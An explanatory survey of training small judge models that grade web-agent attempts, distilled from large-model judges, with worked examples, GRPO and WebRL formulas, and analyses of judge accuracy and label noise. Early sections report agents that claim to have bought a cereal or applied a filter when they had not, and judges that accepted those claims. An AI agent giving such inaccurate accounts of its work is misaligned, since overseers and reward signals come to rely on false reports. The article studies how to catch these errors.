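# Small outcome reward models for web agents, distilled from frontier-model judges

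## Judging whether a web agent succeeded, and why the judge might be distilled

A web agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that operates a browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls, then gives an answer or stops. Developers can improve an agent by reinforcement learning, in which they let it attempt many tasks and adjust it after each batch to make the actions from successful attempts more likely. They need a verdict on whether each attempt succeeded, and one training run can need tens of thousands of verdicts. Large proprietary models can supply these, but some researchers instead train a much smaller model, of about 4 to 9 billion parameters, to give the verdicts the large model would have given. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. Here the larger model is the teacher judge and the smaller one is the student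 judge.

### One order of cereal

VisualWebArena is a set of tasks on imitation websites where the agent has to interpret images. One task is to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box from the shop's Cereals category. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an attempt in which the agent put a matching product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, in the cart, told the user it had found the cheapest such cereal, and stopped without placing the order. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o read the record and marked the attempt successful, explaining that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

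The agent failed because the instruction was to buy the product, and no order confirmation page ever appeared. Nearly everything else in that record suggests success: the category and product are right, and the closing message reads as if the task were done. The agent's own account makes the failure harder to catch, because judges tend to accept it. Lù and colleagues also describe an agent that claimed to have applied a search filter when it had not, and a judge that repeated the claim.

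Even if the agent had checked out properly, more than one purchase might deserve a pass, because two boxes might share the lowest price and people could disagree about what counts as a graphic character. Prices and stock also change on a real shopping site, so an answer that was correct on Monday can be wrong by Friday. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection recorded on real websites, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution.

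A problem like the cereal one also occurs with forms. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent that had to produce a sales report entered the right dates but stopped without running the report. A screenshot of that page shows a correctly filled form, even though the task is not done. Of the 102 failed runs that the researchers sorted by cause, 8 failed because of an incomplete form or edit.

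Human annotators also disagree sometimes. When Lù and colleagues had a second annotator review one agent's attempts, the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. A judge that agrees with a single annotator on about 90% of attempts is therefore close to the level of agreement expected from a second human.

### What a judge reads, and what a program can check

The record of one attempt is a trajectory: the instruction, the pages seen, the actions taken and the final answer. Lù and colleagues write its core as an alternating sequence,

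o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action and each r is the agent's stated reason for it. An observation can hold a screenshot, or a text outline of the page's elements known as an accessibility tree, or both. The model that chooses the actions, the one in training, is the policy. An outcome reward model is a trained model that reads a trajectory and says whether the agent completed the task, which gives one reward for the whole attempt.

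The older way to get that reward is a rule-based check, a program written for one task. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a large set of them. When the task calls for an answer in words, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference. An exact match accepts only the reference, an inclusion test accepts any answer that contains the required strings, and a fuzzy match uses GPT-4 to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, so some of these checks also depend on a language model. When the task changes something on the site, the program inspects the site. For example, if the task is to ask on a forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks that its URL is in the "nyc" forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

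A check of this kind would have caught the cereal failure, since it can look for an order in the shop's own records. But someone has to write it by hand, with access to the site's internals that outside researchers don't have on a live shop. It is also too strict about wording. A forum post that asked about "bringing a car to New York" would fail. Lù and colleagues give a real case in which an agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the check rejected it because the sentence was not identical to the park's name.

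Two numbers separate these kinds of error. Precision is the share of truly successful trajectories among those that a judge passes. Recall is the share that a judge passes among all the trajectories that truly succeeded. With TP for correct passes, FP for false passes (failed trajectories that the judge calls successes) and FN for missed successes,

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

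F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Lù and colleagues compared the official rule-based checks with the experts' verdicts and measured a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, for an F1 of 67.1%. The rules were usually right when they marked an attempt successful, but they missed over four in ten real successes. The language-model judges in the same comparison had higher recall, but none had a precision above 70%.

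The strictness persists with newer agents. Gan and colleagues had people review the failed runs of an agent built on GPT-5.5 under four settings. In each setting, the reviewers changed between 9 and 14 of 165 tasks from failure to success, which raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Because they reviewed only the failures, the audit could not lower the score, and it doesn't show how many of the passes were false.

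### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from a few shared task collections. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Researchers run these copies on their own machines and can reset them to the same starting state. WebArena-Lite, from *VisualAgentBench* (2024), has refined versions of 165 of those tasks and adds 1,186 training samples, each with its own reward function.

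The other collections test agents on live websites, whose pages the researchers don't control. Online-Mind2Web, by Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 sites. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and its tasks tend to be easy. Xue and colleagues solved 51% of a sample of 100 with a simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result. *DeepShop* (2025) consists of shopping queries that combine product attributes, search filters and sorting preferences, at three levels of difficulty.

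AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) tests judges on 1,302 expert-labeled trajectories from five benchmarks, produced by agents built on four different models.

### Learning from one reward at the end

A reward that arrives once, after the last click, is thin information. The attempt may have taken thirty steps, and the number does not show which of them mattered. A common way to learn from it anyway is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. The policy attempts the same task several times. Each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ, and its advantage is the distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

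Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The update then makes the text from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text from the other attempts less likely. A cap, called the "clip", limits how far a single update can move the policy. Some other methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Suppose the policy tries the cereal order four times and the judge passes only the attempt that ended in a purchase. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the purchase gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the judge also wrongly passes the attempt that stopped at the cart, that one error changes all four advantages, to +1 for the two passed attempts and −1 for the other two. The update then reinforces stopping at the cart as much as buying.

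Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, extended the method to agents that look at screenshots of live websites. A trajectory earns a positive reward only if the agent kept to the required output format and the judge called the task complete. Repeated format errors bring a negative reward, and everything else gets zero. All the text the policy wrote across the turns of a trajectory receives the same advantage. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, so Yang and colleagues discard such groups. *VeriGate* (2026) also describes this limitation. The main *OpenWebRL* run collected about 54,000 trajectories, and Yang and colleagues give 43,200 as the number of judge calls in a typical run.

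The alternative is process supervision, in which a model scores every step. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, each token gets the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. A bad click early in an attempt therefore doesn't lower the sum for the good clicks that follow, though a late one lowers it for everything before it. This signal is richer, but it requires a judge that can tell whether an intermediate click helped, which an outcome reward model doesn't need to do.

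### Where the model judge came from

The idea of using a general model to grade web agents goes back to *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The WebVoyager paper used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, for the same purpose at about the same time, but did not study its verdicts closely. Pan and colleagues built two kinds of judge. The first gave GPT-4V the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot, and asked for reasoning followed by a verdict. In the second, a small open model described the screenshot in writing, and a text-only model, either GPT-4 or the open model Mixtral, reasoned from the description. The small model was trained on descriptions of 1,263 screenshots, written by GPT-4V and corrected by people, so this early judge already involved a little distillation.

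On WebArena, the three judges matched the rule-based checks on 74.4% to 82.1% of trajectories. On 120 Android phone tasks, they matched human verdicts on 89.8% to 92.9%. The WebArena agent succeeded on only about 15% of tasks, so a judge that marked every trajectory a failure would have agreed with the checks about 85% of the time, more often than any of the three judges did. Some of the disagreement must come from errors in the checks, which Lù and colleagues later found miss real successes. Agreement alone is a poor measure of a judge when successes are rare, so precision and recall are needed as well.

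The agents improved when they used the judges' verdicts, which is better evidence that the verdicts were informative. In one experiment, the WebArena agent reflected on its mistakes and tried again whenever the judge reported a failure, and its success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms. In another, Pan and colleagues trained a phone agent to imitate only the steps that a judge rated as helpful. Its successes on 52 iPhone test tasks rose from 8 to 14, compared with 11 when it trained on its own attempts unfiltered. These counts are small, but a larger Android experiment also showed an improvement, from 15 successes to an average of 26 out of 96.

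In a study they call preliminary, Pan and colleagues also noticed that missed successes hurt the retrying agent more than false passes did. After a missed success, the agent redid a finished task and nearly always spoiled the result, whereas after a false pass it only lost the chance to retry. Missed successes are probably not the worse error in reinforcement learning, where the update rewards whatever the judge passes. Lù and colleagues put precision first for that reason.

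### The case for a distilled judge

A distilled judge learns only to grade, whereas a distilled agent, the subject of *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), learns to act by imitating a stronger agent's trajectories. Yang and colleagues trained both. Their 4-billion-parameter agent first imitated 412 trajectories by a much larger open model, and they separately trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had graded. Not every small judge is distilled from a large one. The reward model in WebRL, the best-known early case, learned from programmatic success checks rather than a proprietary judge's labels.

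Tasks on live websites often lack reliable checks. The argument for training a student judge for these tasks depends on four premises, and if any of them is false, there is little reason to train one.

1. The teacher judge is accurate enough. The student learns from the teacher's verdicts, mistakes included, and has nothing else to correct them by. A teacher that passes full carts as purchases will tend to produce a student that does too.

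2. The student keeps that accuracy. Researchers usually measure teacher agreement, the share of trajectories on which the student gives the teacher's verdict, because it needs no human labels. It does not settle human agreement. If the teacher matches people on 85% of trajectories and the student matches the teacher on 90%, the student could match people on anything from 75% to 95%, depending on whether its departures from the teacher add new errors or happen to undo old ones.

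3. The teacher's cost or delay limits training. A group that can afford the teacher on every attempt, and gets the verdicts back in time for the next update, gains little from a student except a new source of error. (Yang and colleagues have a further motive, which is that other researchers can rerun the work without depending on a closed model.)

4. The student still works where the agent goes. The agent may visit websites that were absent from the student's training data. It also changes as it learns, so that late in a run the student is grading behaviour unlike anything it saw in training. *DeepSeekMath* raises the same worry about mathematics and tries a remedy: keep retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in. For a distilled web judge, that would mean going back to the teacher for fresh verdicts, and paying for them again.

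## The WebRL reward model

*WEBRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter outcome reward model on the results of rule-based checks. The paper first appeared online in November 2024 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the next year.

According to the WebRL paper, WebArena-Lite has far too few training tasks to train a strong agent, so WebRL keeps generating new ones during training. Nobody writes a check for success on the generated tasks, so a reward model has to grade the agent's attempts.

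### What the model reads

The model gets the instruction, the list of the agent's past actions and the HTML of the final page, which is the code that defines the page's text and controls. Qi and colleagues leave out the earlier pages because HTML is long and a language model can take in only so much text at once. They cut training inputs at 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt asks whether the agent completed the task and allows two answers, "YES" and "NO". The reward comes from comparing the two probabilities:

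r = 1 if P(YES) > P(NO), otherwise r = 0

The model answers YES or NO without first writing out any reasoning. A developer could make it stricter by requiring, for example, that YES be three times as probable as NO. The model would then probably pass fewer failures but miss more successes. WebRL only requires that YES be more probable than NO.

In one task in the paper, the agent has to use a shop's administration panel to list the canceled orders for a recipient named Jennifer White, sorted by decreasing total value. It opens the Sales menu, follows the link to Orders and clears the old filters. If it then sets the right filters and sorts the table, the final page should provide the evidence in its filter settings and matching orders. If it stops after clearing the filters, the page will show other people's orders, and the model should answer NO.

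Some tasks can't be judged from the final page alone. In a WebArena task from Zhou and colleagues, the agent must compare the walking and driving times between AMC Waterfront and Randyland. Suppose the agent finds a driving time of 20 minutes, then switches the map to walking and finds a time of 2 hours 58 minutes. It reports both times and exits, but the final page shows only the walking time.

The driving time can still reach the reward model through the action history. WebRL's agent may attach a note to an action, quoting information from the current page that it will need later. If it noted "driving: 20 minutes", and the history keeps the notes as the paper's action format suggests, the reward model can check the answer against the note, but it can't check the note against the map. If the agent misread the drive as 30 minutes and wrote that in both the note and the answer, the record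 would look consistent and the reward model would be unlikely to answer NO.

This problem is rarer in WebArena-Lite than it would be on the open web, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Agent Bench*, removed the tasks that involve more than one website. Many single-site tasks still involve several pages, though.

### Where the labels came from

Each WebArena-Lite training sample comes with a demonstration trajectory and a reward function. Qi and colleagues rewrote the instructions and changed details such as place and product names, then adjusted the reward functions to match. For example, changing the two places in a question about distance also changes the answer the reward function should accept.

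They then let agents attempt these tasks and used the reward functions to label each attempt. According to the main text, the attempts came from WebRL and some of the comparison methods, but the appendix mentions all of the comparison methods and not WebRL. The attempts and the original samples made up a training set of 12,200. At most 1,186 of those are original demonstrations, so about 11,000 must be agents' attempts. A judge needs to see failed attempts to learn to tell them from successes, but the paper doesn't give the share of failures.

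WebRL's reward model was not distilled from GPT-4, though the adjusted checks may have kept WebArena's fuzzy match, in which GPT-4 compares two short answers but does not grade the trajectory. WebRL also uses a different model, GPT-4o, to write new tasks and filter out those that the sites can't support, such as asking the map for the weather or a hotel booking. Neither use involves deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

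The distilled judge of Yang and colleagues is the same size and learned from about as many attempts, but its labels came from GPT-4.1.

Labels from checks can also be wrong. Lù and colleagues compared official checks with expert verdicts and found that the checks missed over four in ten real successes. A model trained on such labels will learn some of the same strictness. The problem is probably smaller here because WebArena-Lite's tasks are cleaner than the originals, but Gan and colleagues still found successes that its checks had marked as failures.

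WebRL trained the reward model for four passes over the data in batches of 128, or about 380 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first tenth of training and then fell along a cosine curve. The model kept its ordinary language-model output layer so that the verdict could draw on what the model had already learned about the words "yes" and "no". The released model, THUDM's *webrl-orm-llama-3.1-8b*, has 8.03 billion parameters and uses the architecture of Meta's open Llama models. It has no model card describing its training and limits.

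### From the verdict to the update

Before using the reward model, Qi and colleagues train the policy to imitate the demonstrations, then run it on the original training tasks and use WebArena-Lite's own checks to find the ones it fails. In each of the eight reinforcement learning phases that follow, GPT-4o writes new tasks modeled on the failed ones, and the researchers keep 500 that pass their filters. The policy attempts these tasks, and the reward model grades the attempts.

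The grades first train a value network, which is the critic in this method. It estimates how likely the policy is to complete instruction I from the current state s, which consists of the current page and the actions so far. For an attempt with verdict r, its loss is

L(V) = −[r log V(s, I) + (1 − r) log(1 − V(s, I))]

The loss is small when V is close to 1 for attempts that the reward model passed and close to 0 for the others. The value network therefore learns to predict the reward model's verdict, which matches actual success only if the reward model is right.

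The method then computes an advantage for every action. Leaving the instruction out of the notation, the advantage of the action at step t is

A(sₜ, aₜ) = λ[rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] + (1 − λ)[r_T − V(sₜ)]

where r_T is the verdict on the whole attempt, rₜ is zero until the last step, and λ is 0.5. The first bracket measures whether the action improved the agent's prospects. The second measures whether the attempt ended better than the value network expected at that point.

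Suppose a click in the middle of an attempt raises the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. If the reward model passes the attempt, the click's advantage is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If it fails the attempt, the advantage is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, so the verdict determines whether the click gets credit or blame. Unlike GRPO, this method gives each action its own advantage, and a good click in a failed attempt is penalized less than a bad one. The experiments discount future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, which weakens the verdict's effect on early actions.

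The policy learns by minimizing

[β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − A]²

where π is the current policy, π_ref is the policy from the previous phase, and β limits how far one phase can move the policy from the last. The loss reaches zero when the new probability of the action is the old one multiplied by e^(A/β). With β = 1 for illustration, the click above has a target probability about 1.49 times the old one if the attempt passed and about 0.90 times if it failed.

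The verdict also determines how WebRL reuses each attempt. Attempts that pass go into a replay buffer for later phases, and the instructions from those that fail serve as examples for generating new tasks. The buffer starts out with the original demonstrations. WebRL reuses only buffered actions to which the current policy gives a typical probability per token between 0.5 and 0.95, which excludes actions the policy has already learned well and those still too unfamiliar. It also limits old data to twice the amount of new data.

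WebRL keeps failures out of the buffer because a failed attempt can contain many correct clicks, which its final reward of zero would penalize. In a test with failures included, the agent improved more slowly and less steadily. However, keeping only successes makes false passes last longer, because a wrongly passed attempt enters the buffer, can return in any later phase, and is never graded again. A success wrongly marked as a failure never enters the buffer, and WebRL uses its instruction to generate more tasks of a kind that the policy can already do. The reward model stays the same through all eight phases.

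### How accurate is it?

Qi and colleagues compared their reward model with three judges on two sets of attempts. The first set came from the WebArena-Lite test tasks and was labeled by the reward functions. The second was a sample of 100 attempts that they labeled by hand. One judge, GPT-4-Turbo, got the same inputs as the reward model. The other two, GPT-4V and a screenshot describer paired with GPT-4-Turbo, used the prompts of Pan and colleagues.

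| Judge | Test tasks, labels from checks | Sampled attempts, labels by hand |
|---|---|---|
| WebRL reward model (8B) | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| Screenshot describer with GPT-4-Turbo | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V | 71.2% | 70.5% |

The reward model leads in all six comparisons, but the sets are small. For an accuracy p measured on n attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval is about ±2 standard errors. If the test set had 165 attempts, the reward model's 80.8% accuracy has a margin of about ±6 percentage points. Its 79.4% accuracy on 100 attempts has a margin of about ±8 points.

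The best GPT-4 judge trails the reward model by 8.2 points on the first set and 6.1 on the second. The lead is likely real, but its size is uncertain. The judges graded the same attempts, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise than treating their scores as separate samples, but the paper reports only totals, not which attempts each judge got right. Under the separate-samples assumption, the error on those gaps is about 9 and 12 points, so neither gap stands out clearly from chance.

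The set sizes don't match the reported percentages. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 100 gives 79.4%, and none out of 165 gives 80.8%. Of all sizes up to 165, only 146 fits the four test-set figures, with 118 correct verdicts for the reward model. Perhaps the researchers left some attempts out, which would hardly change the error.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Qi and colleagues don't report what share of the test attempts succeeded. If the attempts came from the policy after imitation but before reinforcement learning, which completes 20.6% of the test tasks, a judge that always answered NO would score 79.4%, close to the reward model's 80.8%. If they came from the fully trained agent, which completes 42.4%, the same judge would score only 57.6%, and 80.8% would be a good result. Qi and colleagues also don't report precision or recall.

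### Why a small model could beat GPT-4 here

GPT-4-Turbo had the same inputs as the small model but did worse, most likely because the small model was trained for this exact job. It learned from thousands of graded attempts on the same five sites used to test it: a shop, the shop's administration panel, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. Many of the test tasks probably also resembled its training tasks, differing only in details such as the product name. A model trained this way can learn to recognize a sales report page where the agent entered the dates but never ran the report. GPT-4-Turbo had to work that out from general knowledge of websites.

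Some of the reward model's lead on the test tasks may come from learning the checks' errors. If a check requires a certain wording and fails a correct answer, a judge that passes the answer is marked wrong, while a model trained on similar checks may have learned to fail it too. The hand-labeled attempts are therefore a fairer comparison. The reward model's lead over the best GPT-4 judge is 2 points smaller there, but that change is too small to be meaningful in samples of this size.

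The labels also explain how the small model could outperform the general models. If it had been trained on GPT-4V's verdicts, it would have learned from a judge that was right about 71% of the time on these attempts. The comparison provides little evidence about other sites, where Qi and colleagues didn't test the model, or about general models released after 2024.

### The agent's gain

WebRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite's 165 test tasks from 4.8% to 42.4%. GLM-4-9B, another open model, rose from 6.1% to 43.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 12.7% to 49.1%. WebArena-Lite's own reward functions computed these scores, so a lenient reward model could not have inflated them directly.

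The reward model doesn't account for all of this gain. Imitating the demonstrations had already brought Llama-3.1-8B to 20.6% before the reward model graded any of its attempts. The remaining 21.8 points came from reinforcement learning as a whole, including the new tasks, the replay buffer and the limit on policy change. Qi and colleagues removed those three parts in turn, and the agent did worse each time. They never replaced the reward model with GPT-4V, or with rule-based checks on tasks that have them. Their ablations therefore don't show how many points the reward model's higher accuracy added, or whether a judge with 72% accuracy would have worked nearly as well.

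### Training without a reward model

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WEBAGENT-R1*, object that WebRL needs training signals from outside. GPT-4-class models write its new tasks, and then an extra model has to grade them. They also say that having to train a reward model is one of the complications that make such methods less practical.

WebAgent-R1 uses WebArena's built-in checks as the reward. It sets aside the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks for testing and trains on the other 647 WebArena tasks, each of which already has a check. The policy first imitates demonstrations, then learns through a version of GRPO adapted to tasks with many steps. It trains only on fresh attempts, so it needs no replay buffer.

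With Wei and colleagues' method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 74 of the 165 test tasks (44.8%), against 70 (42.4%) with WebRL. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the two methods are tied. The results differ more by site, though each site has even fewer tasks. WebRL did better on the forum (63.2% against 47.4%) and the map, while Wei and colleagues' method did better on the shop (44.4% against 31.1%) and the code-hosting site. Researchers who have a few hundred tasks with working checks can therefore match WebRL without a reward model. Whether checks or a reward model make the better reward is still unclear, because the samples are small and the two methods also differ in their training tasks and learning algorithms.

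The objection is weaker for tasks that have no built-in checks. WebArena's annotators wrote its 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates and gave every task a way to test the result, so Wei and colleagues didn't need to train a grader. Their reward depends partly on an outside model if the default checks still include the fuzzy match.

*WEBSERV* (2025), which describes a system for running many web agents at once, also notes that in the setup of Wei and colleagues, several agents can share one web server, and their actions can interfere with one another and make training unstable. Interference could also corrupt the reward. If two agents are posting to the same forum and a check looks at the latest post, it may grade one agent on the other's post. A judge that reads each agent's own trajectory avoids that mistake, although the pages in the trajectory may still contain the other agent's changes.

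Both methods still need someone to write checks. WebRL uses them to train its reward model, and Wei and colleagues use them throughout. On live sites without checks, the labels for a reward model have to come from people or another model.

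## How a small judge is trained from a larger one

To train a student judge, researchers collect trajectories and have the teacher judge grade them. They then choose which parts of each trajectory the student gets as input and what it should output. Finally, they fine-tune the student to produce that output and set a rule for converting it into a reward.

The simplest example is OpenWebRL-Judge-8B, which Yang and colleagues presented in June 2026. They trained it to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts and explanations for 12,500 attempts from online training. They don't name the model they fine-tuned, but it may have been Qwen3-VL-8B, which they use without the judge training as a comparison.

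### From one attempt to a verdict

In one example, the agent has to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It searches a medical directory for "dentist", filters the results to five stars, and answers with a dentist 0.2 miles away. But the directory was searching around Quincy, Washington, so the dentist's address is in zip code 98848, and the 0.2 miles is the distance from the center of that search.

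The judge gets the instruction, the agent's answer, the three most recent screenshots and a history of the actions. After each action, the history includes feedback from the browser software, which compares the page before and after. The feedback might report that a click opened a new page, or that a text field now holds something other than what the agent typed. The history leaves out the agent's reasoning. In this attempt, the agent had reasoned that Quincy was in the "zip code 98011 area", and a judge that read this might have believed it.

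The judge is instructed to trust the screenshots over the history where they conflict, and to give its reasons before its verdict. In the example, it notes that the search location was still Quincy and ends with "NOT SUCCESS". A short program converts this verdict to a reward of zero. The program checks for "NOT SUCCESS" first, because that phrase also contains "SUCCESS", and treats output with neither phrase as a failure.

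In many attempts, the agent runs out of steps, hits a browser error or stops without an answer. The software skips the judge for these attempts and gives them no positive reward, so the student mostly grades attempts like the dentist search, in which the agent claims to have finished.

### Collecting the attempts

Yang and colleagues took their attempts from online training, so the student learned from behavior much like what it would later grade. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, aimed for variety instead. They trained OS-Shepherd-9B to judge computer use on websites, phones and desktops, and ran agents from five model families so that it would not tie success to one agent's style. They also added attempts from open collections and sought out many failed ones. They filtered out attempts that a website had blocked, because these would have taught the judge to recognize a blocked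 page but little about unfinished tasks.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 11,094 trajectories from existing collections to train SeekJudge-9B. Only 594 of these (5.4%) came from the web, and the rest came from Android phones and desktop computers. The World State Model, a judge from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SEAgent*, had the smallest training set. It learned from about 860 GPT-4o evaluations, all of attempts in the Chrome browser within OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

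### The training loss

Let x be everything the judge reads and y the teacher's verdict. If the student has to give only a verdict, the loss for one trajectory is

L = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's verdict. A student that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. WebRL's reward model learned to output a bare verdict in this way, though with labels from checks.

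If the student also has to explain itself, the teacher's rationale becomes part of the target. With r₁ to rₙ as the tokens of the rationale, ordinary fine-tuning gives

L = −Σₖ log p(rₖ | x, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) − log p(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

The sum runs over the whole rationale, and the last term is the verdict. In the dentist example, the rationale is about 140 words and the verdict is two. If every token counts equally, nearly all of the loss comes from the rationale, and a student could get better at imitating the teacher's wording without getting much better at grading. A developer can guard against this by giving the verdict term a larger weight.

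The rationale is still useful because a bare "NOT SUCCESS" label doesn't identify the location as the problem. The student would have to learn that by comparing many failed searches, whereas a rationale points to the evidence directly. The student can then describe what the page shows before it gives a verdict on a new attempt.

During training, though, the last term depends on the teacher's rationale, while in use the student has to continue from its own. If it misreads the location early in its rationale, the verdict will probably reflect the mistake. The rationale can also vary from one run to the next. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues reran judges on identical inputs, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed.

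The World State Model writes a step-by-step analysis of the screenshots, marks which actions helped and which led to failure or repetition, and then judges the whole attempt. Sun and colleagues also trained it to describe what changed between screenshots, which raised its precision by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points on three test sets. This suggests that practice at noticing changes also improves the model's verdicts.

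### Labels from a teacher, from people and from checks

A teacher judge can label thousands of attempts in a day, but it tends to err by accepting failures. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on the OSReward benchmark, which has 1,019 trajectories with careful human labels, 43% of them successes. The models wrongly accepted failures about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. Every model's most common error was accepting an incomplete task.

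The effect on training labels can be large. GPT-4o accepted 96.8% of the successes in that benchmark but rejected only 69.0% of the failures. In 1,000 such trajectories, it would pass about 416 of the 430 successes and 177 of the 570 failures, so 30% of its "success" labels would be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in the test, would pass about 392 successes and 63 failures, so 14% of its "success" labels would be wrong.

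This consistent leniency does more harm than random errors would, because random errors have no pattern for a student trained on thousands of examples to learn.

Human labels are better but slow to produce. Sun and colleagues had three people label every trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. This work, including a further check of the hardest cases, took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, the 12,500 labels for OpenWebRL-Judge-8B would have taken about 9,800 hours, close to five years of full-time work for one person.

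A single pass by one person would cost much less but would bring back a good deal of error. Wan and colleagues had an independent expert judge 278 deliberately difficult trajectories without seeing the existing labels, and the expert matched the final labels on 80.9% of them. The expert marked some failures as successes and some successes as failures. Some labels were wrong even after an annotator had checked them twice. An audit by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, flagged 51 of these labels, and two reviewers then corrected 12.

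Rule-based checks cost almost nothing per label once written, but a student trained on their labels can learn their strictness and outdated answers.

Wan and colleagues tested how often checks are wrong by running Codex on about 1,000 trajectories that checks had labeled. The verdicts differed on 71. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from Codex, and agreed with Codex on 48 and with the checks on 23. So the checks were probably wrong on at least about 5% of the trajectories. This comparison would miss any errors that Codex and the checks had in common.

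SeekJudge-9B combined these sources. It started from about 20 human-labeled trajectories, got most of its training data from teacher models, and used about 1,000 attempts labeled by checks to adjust the score it gives in reinforcement learning.

### Keeping only the labels that judges agree on

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the teacher's errors from OS-Shepherd's training data. Several strong judges graded each trajectory using varying numbers of screenshots. A trajectory stayed in the data only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the trajectories passed this filter. The process produced 96,600 training samples from 321,631 individual verdicts, with at most two samples per trajectory.

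A filter that keeps only the trajectories on which all the judges agree works less well when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of trajectories. If their errors were independent, all three would be right on 72.9% of trajectories and wrong on 0.1%, so the filter would keep 73%, with about one wrong label in 700. If instead all three were wrong together on 6% of trajectories, and each made its remaining errors alone, the filter would keep 88%, and about 7% of the kept labels would be wrong.

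In *OSReward*, strong judges tended to fail on the same hard trajectories, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point. This suggests that the judges' errors overlap. Sun and colleagues call the retained labels reliable in practice, and the filter does remove many doubtful ones, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share, such as believing a convincing false claim.

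It also removes many of the most useful training cases, since judges disagree most when an attempt is hard to grade. Sun and colleagues partly made up for this with a second stage of training. After fine-tuning, the student still accepted some failed attempts that looked like successes, but on many of them its verdict was right in some samples and wrong in others. They collected these cases and trained the student on them with GRPO, which needs such mixed results.

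The rationales also come from the ensemble. Mixing the styles of several judges made early training unstable, so Sun and colleagues normally used the rationale from one strong judge. If that judge had disagreed with the final label or had not graded the trajectory, they used a rationale from another judge that agreed with the label.

### Which screenshots the student reads

A judge can't evaluate some tasks, such as WebArena's comparison of walking and driving times, from the final page alone. But giving a small judge every screenshot can make it perform worse, even when the screenshots include the one it needs.

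Wan and colleagues tested this by running CUAJudge, a judging method that puts all the images into one input, on an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. They used Codex to find 123 trajectories whose outcome was clear from a single screenshot. They always gave the judge that screenshot, then added others from the same trajectory in order. As they added images, precision (the share of attempts passed by the judge that had actually succeeded) fell from 56% to 45%, while recall rose slightly.

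At least for this judge, the added screenshots lowered the F1 score because of their content, not because they made the input longer. Wan and colleagues tested this by replacing them with images of noise that took up the same number of tokens. The score held steady up to eight noise images and then rose, whereas with real screenshots it fell from 68% to 61%.

The test doesn't show why real screenshots make the judge more lenient. One plausible reason is that most pages in a failed attempt show progress. In the cereal order from VisualWebArena, for instance, each extra page would look like part of a successful purchase.

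*SEAgent* reports a more extreme result with an older model. On AgentRewardBench, the precision of an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64.1% with the last screenshot to 25.4% with all of them, while GPT-4o's rose from 68.1% to 72.1%. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the small model's lack of training on long series of high-resolution screenshots. This explanation gives length a larger role than the noise test does, but the two experiments used different models, and both explanations could be right. The World State Model, the same 7B model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's evaluations, reached 71.6% precision with all the screenshots, so fine-tuning can correct a weakness in the untrained judge.

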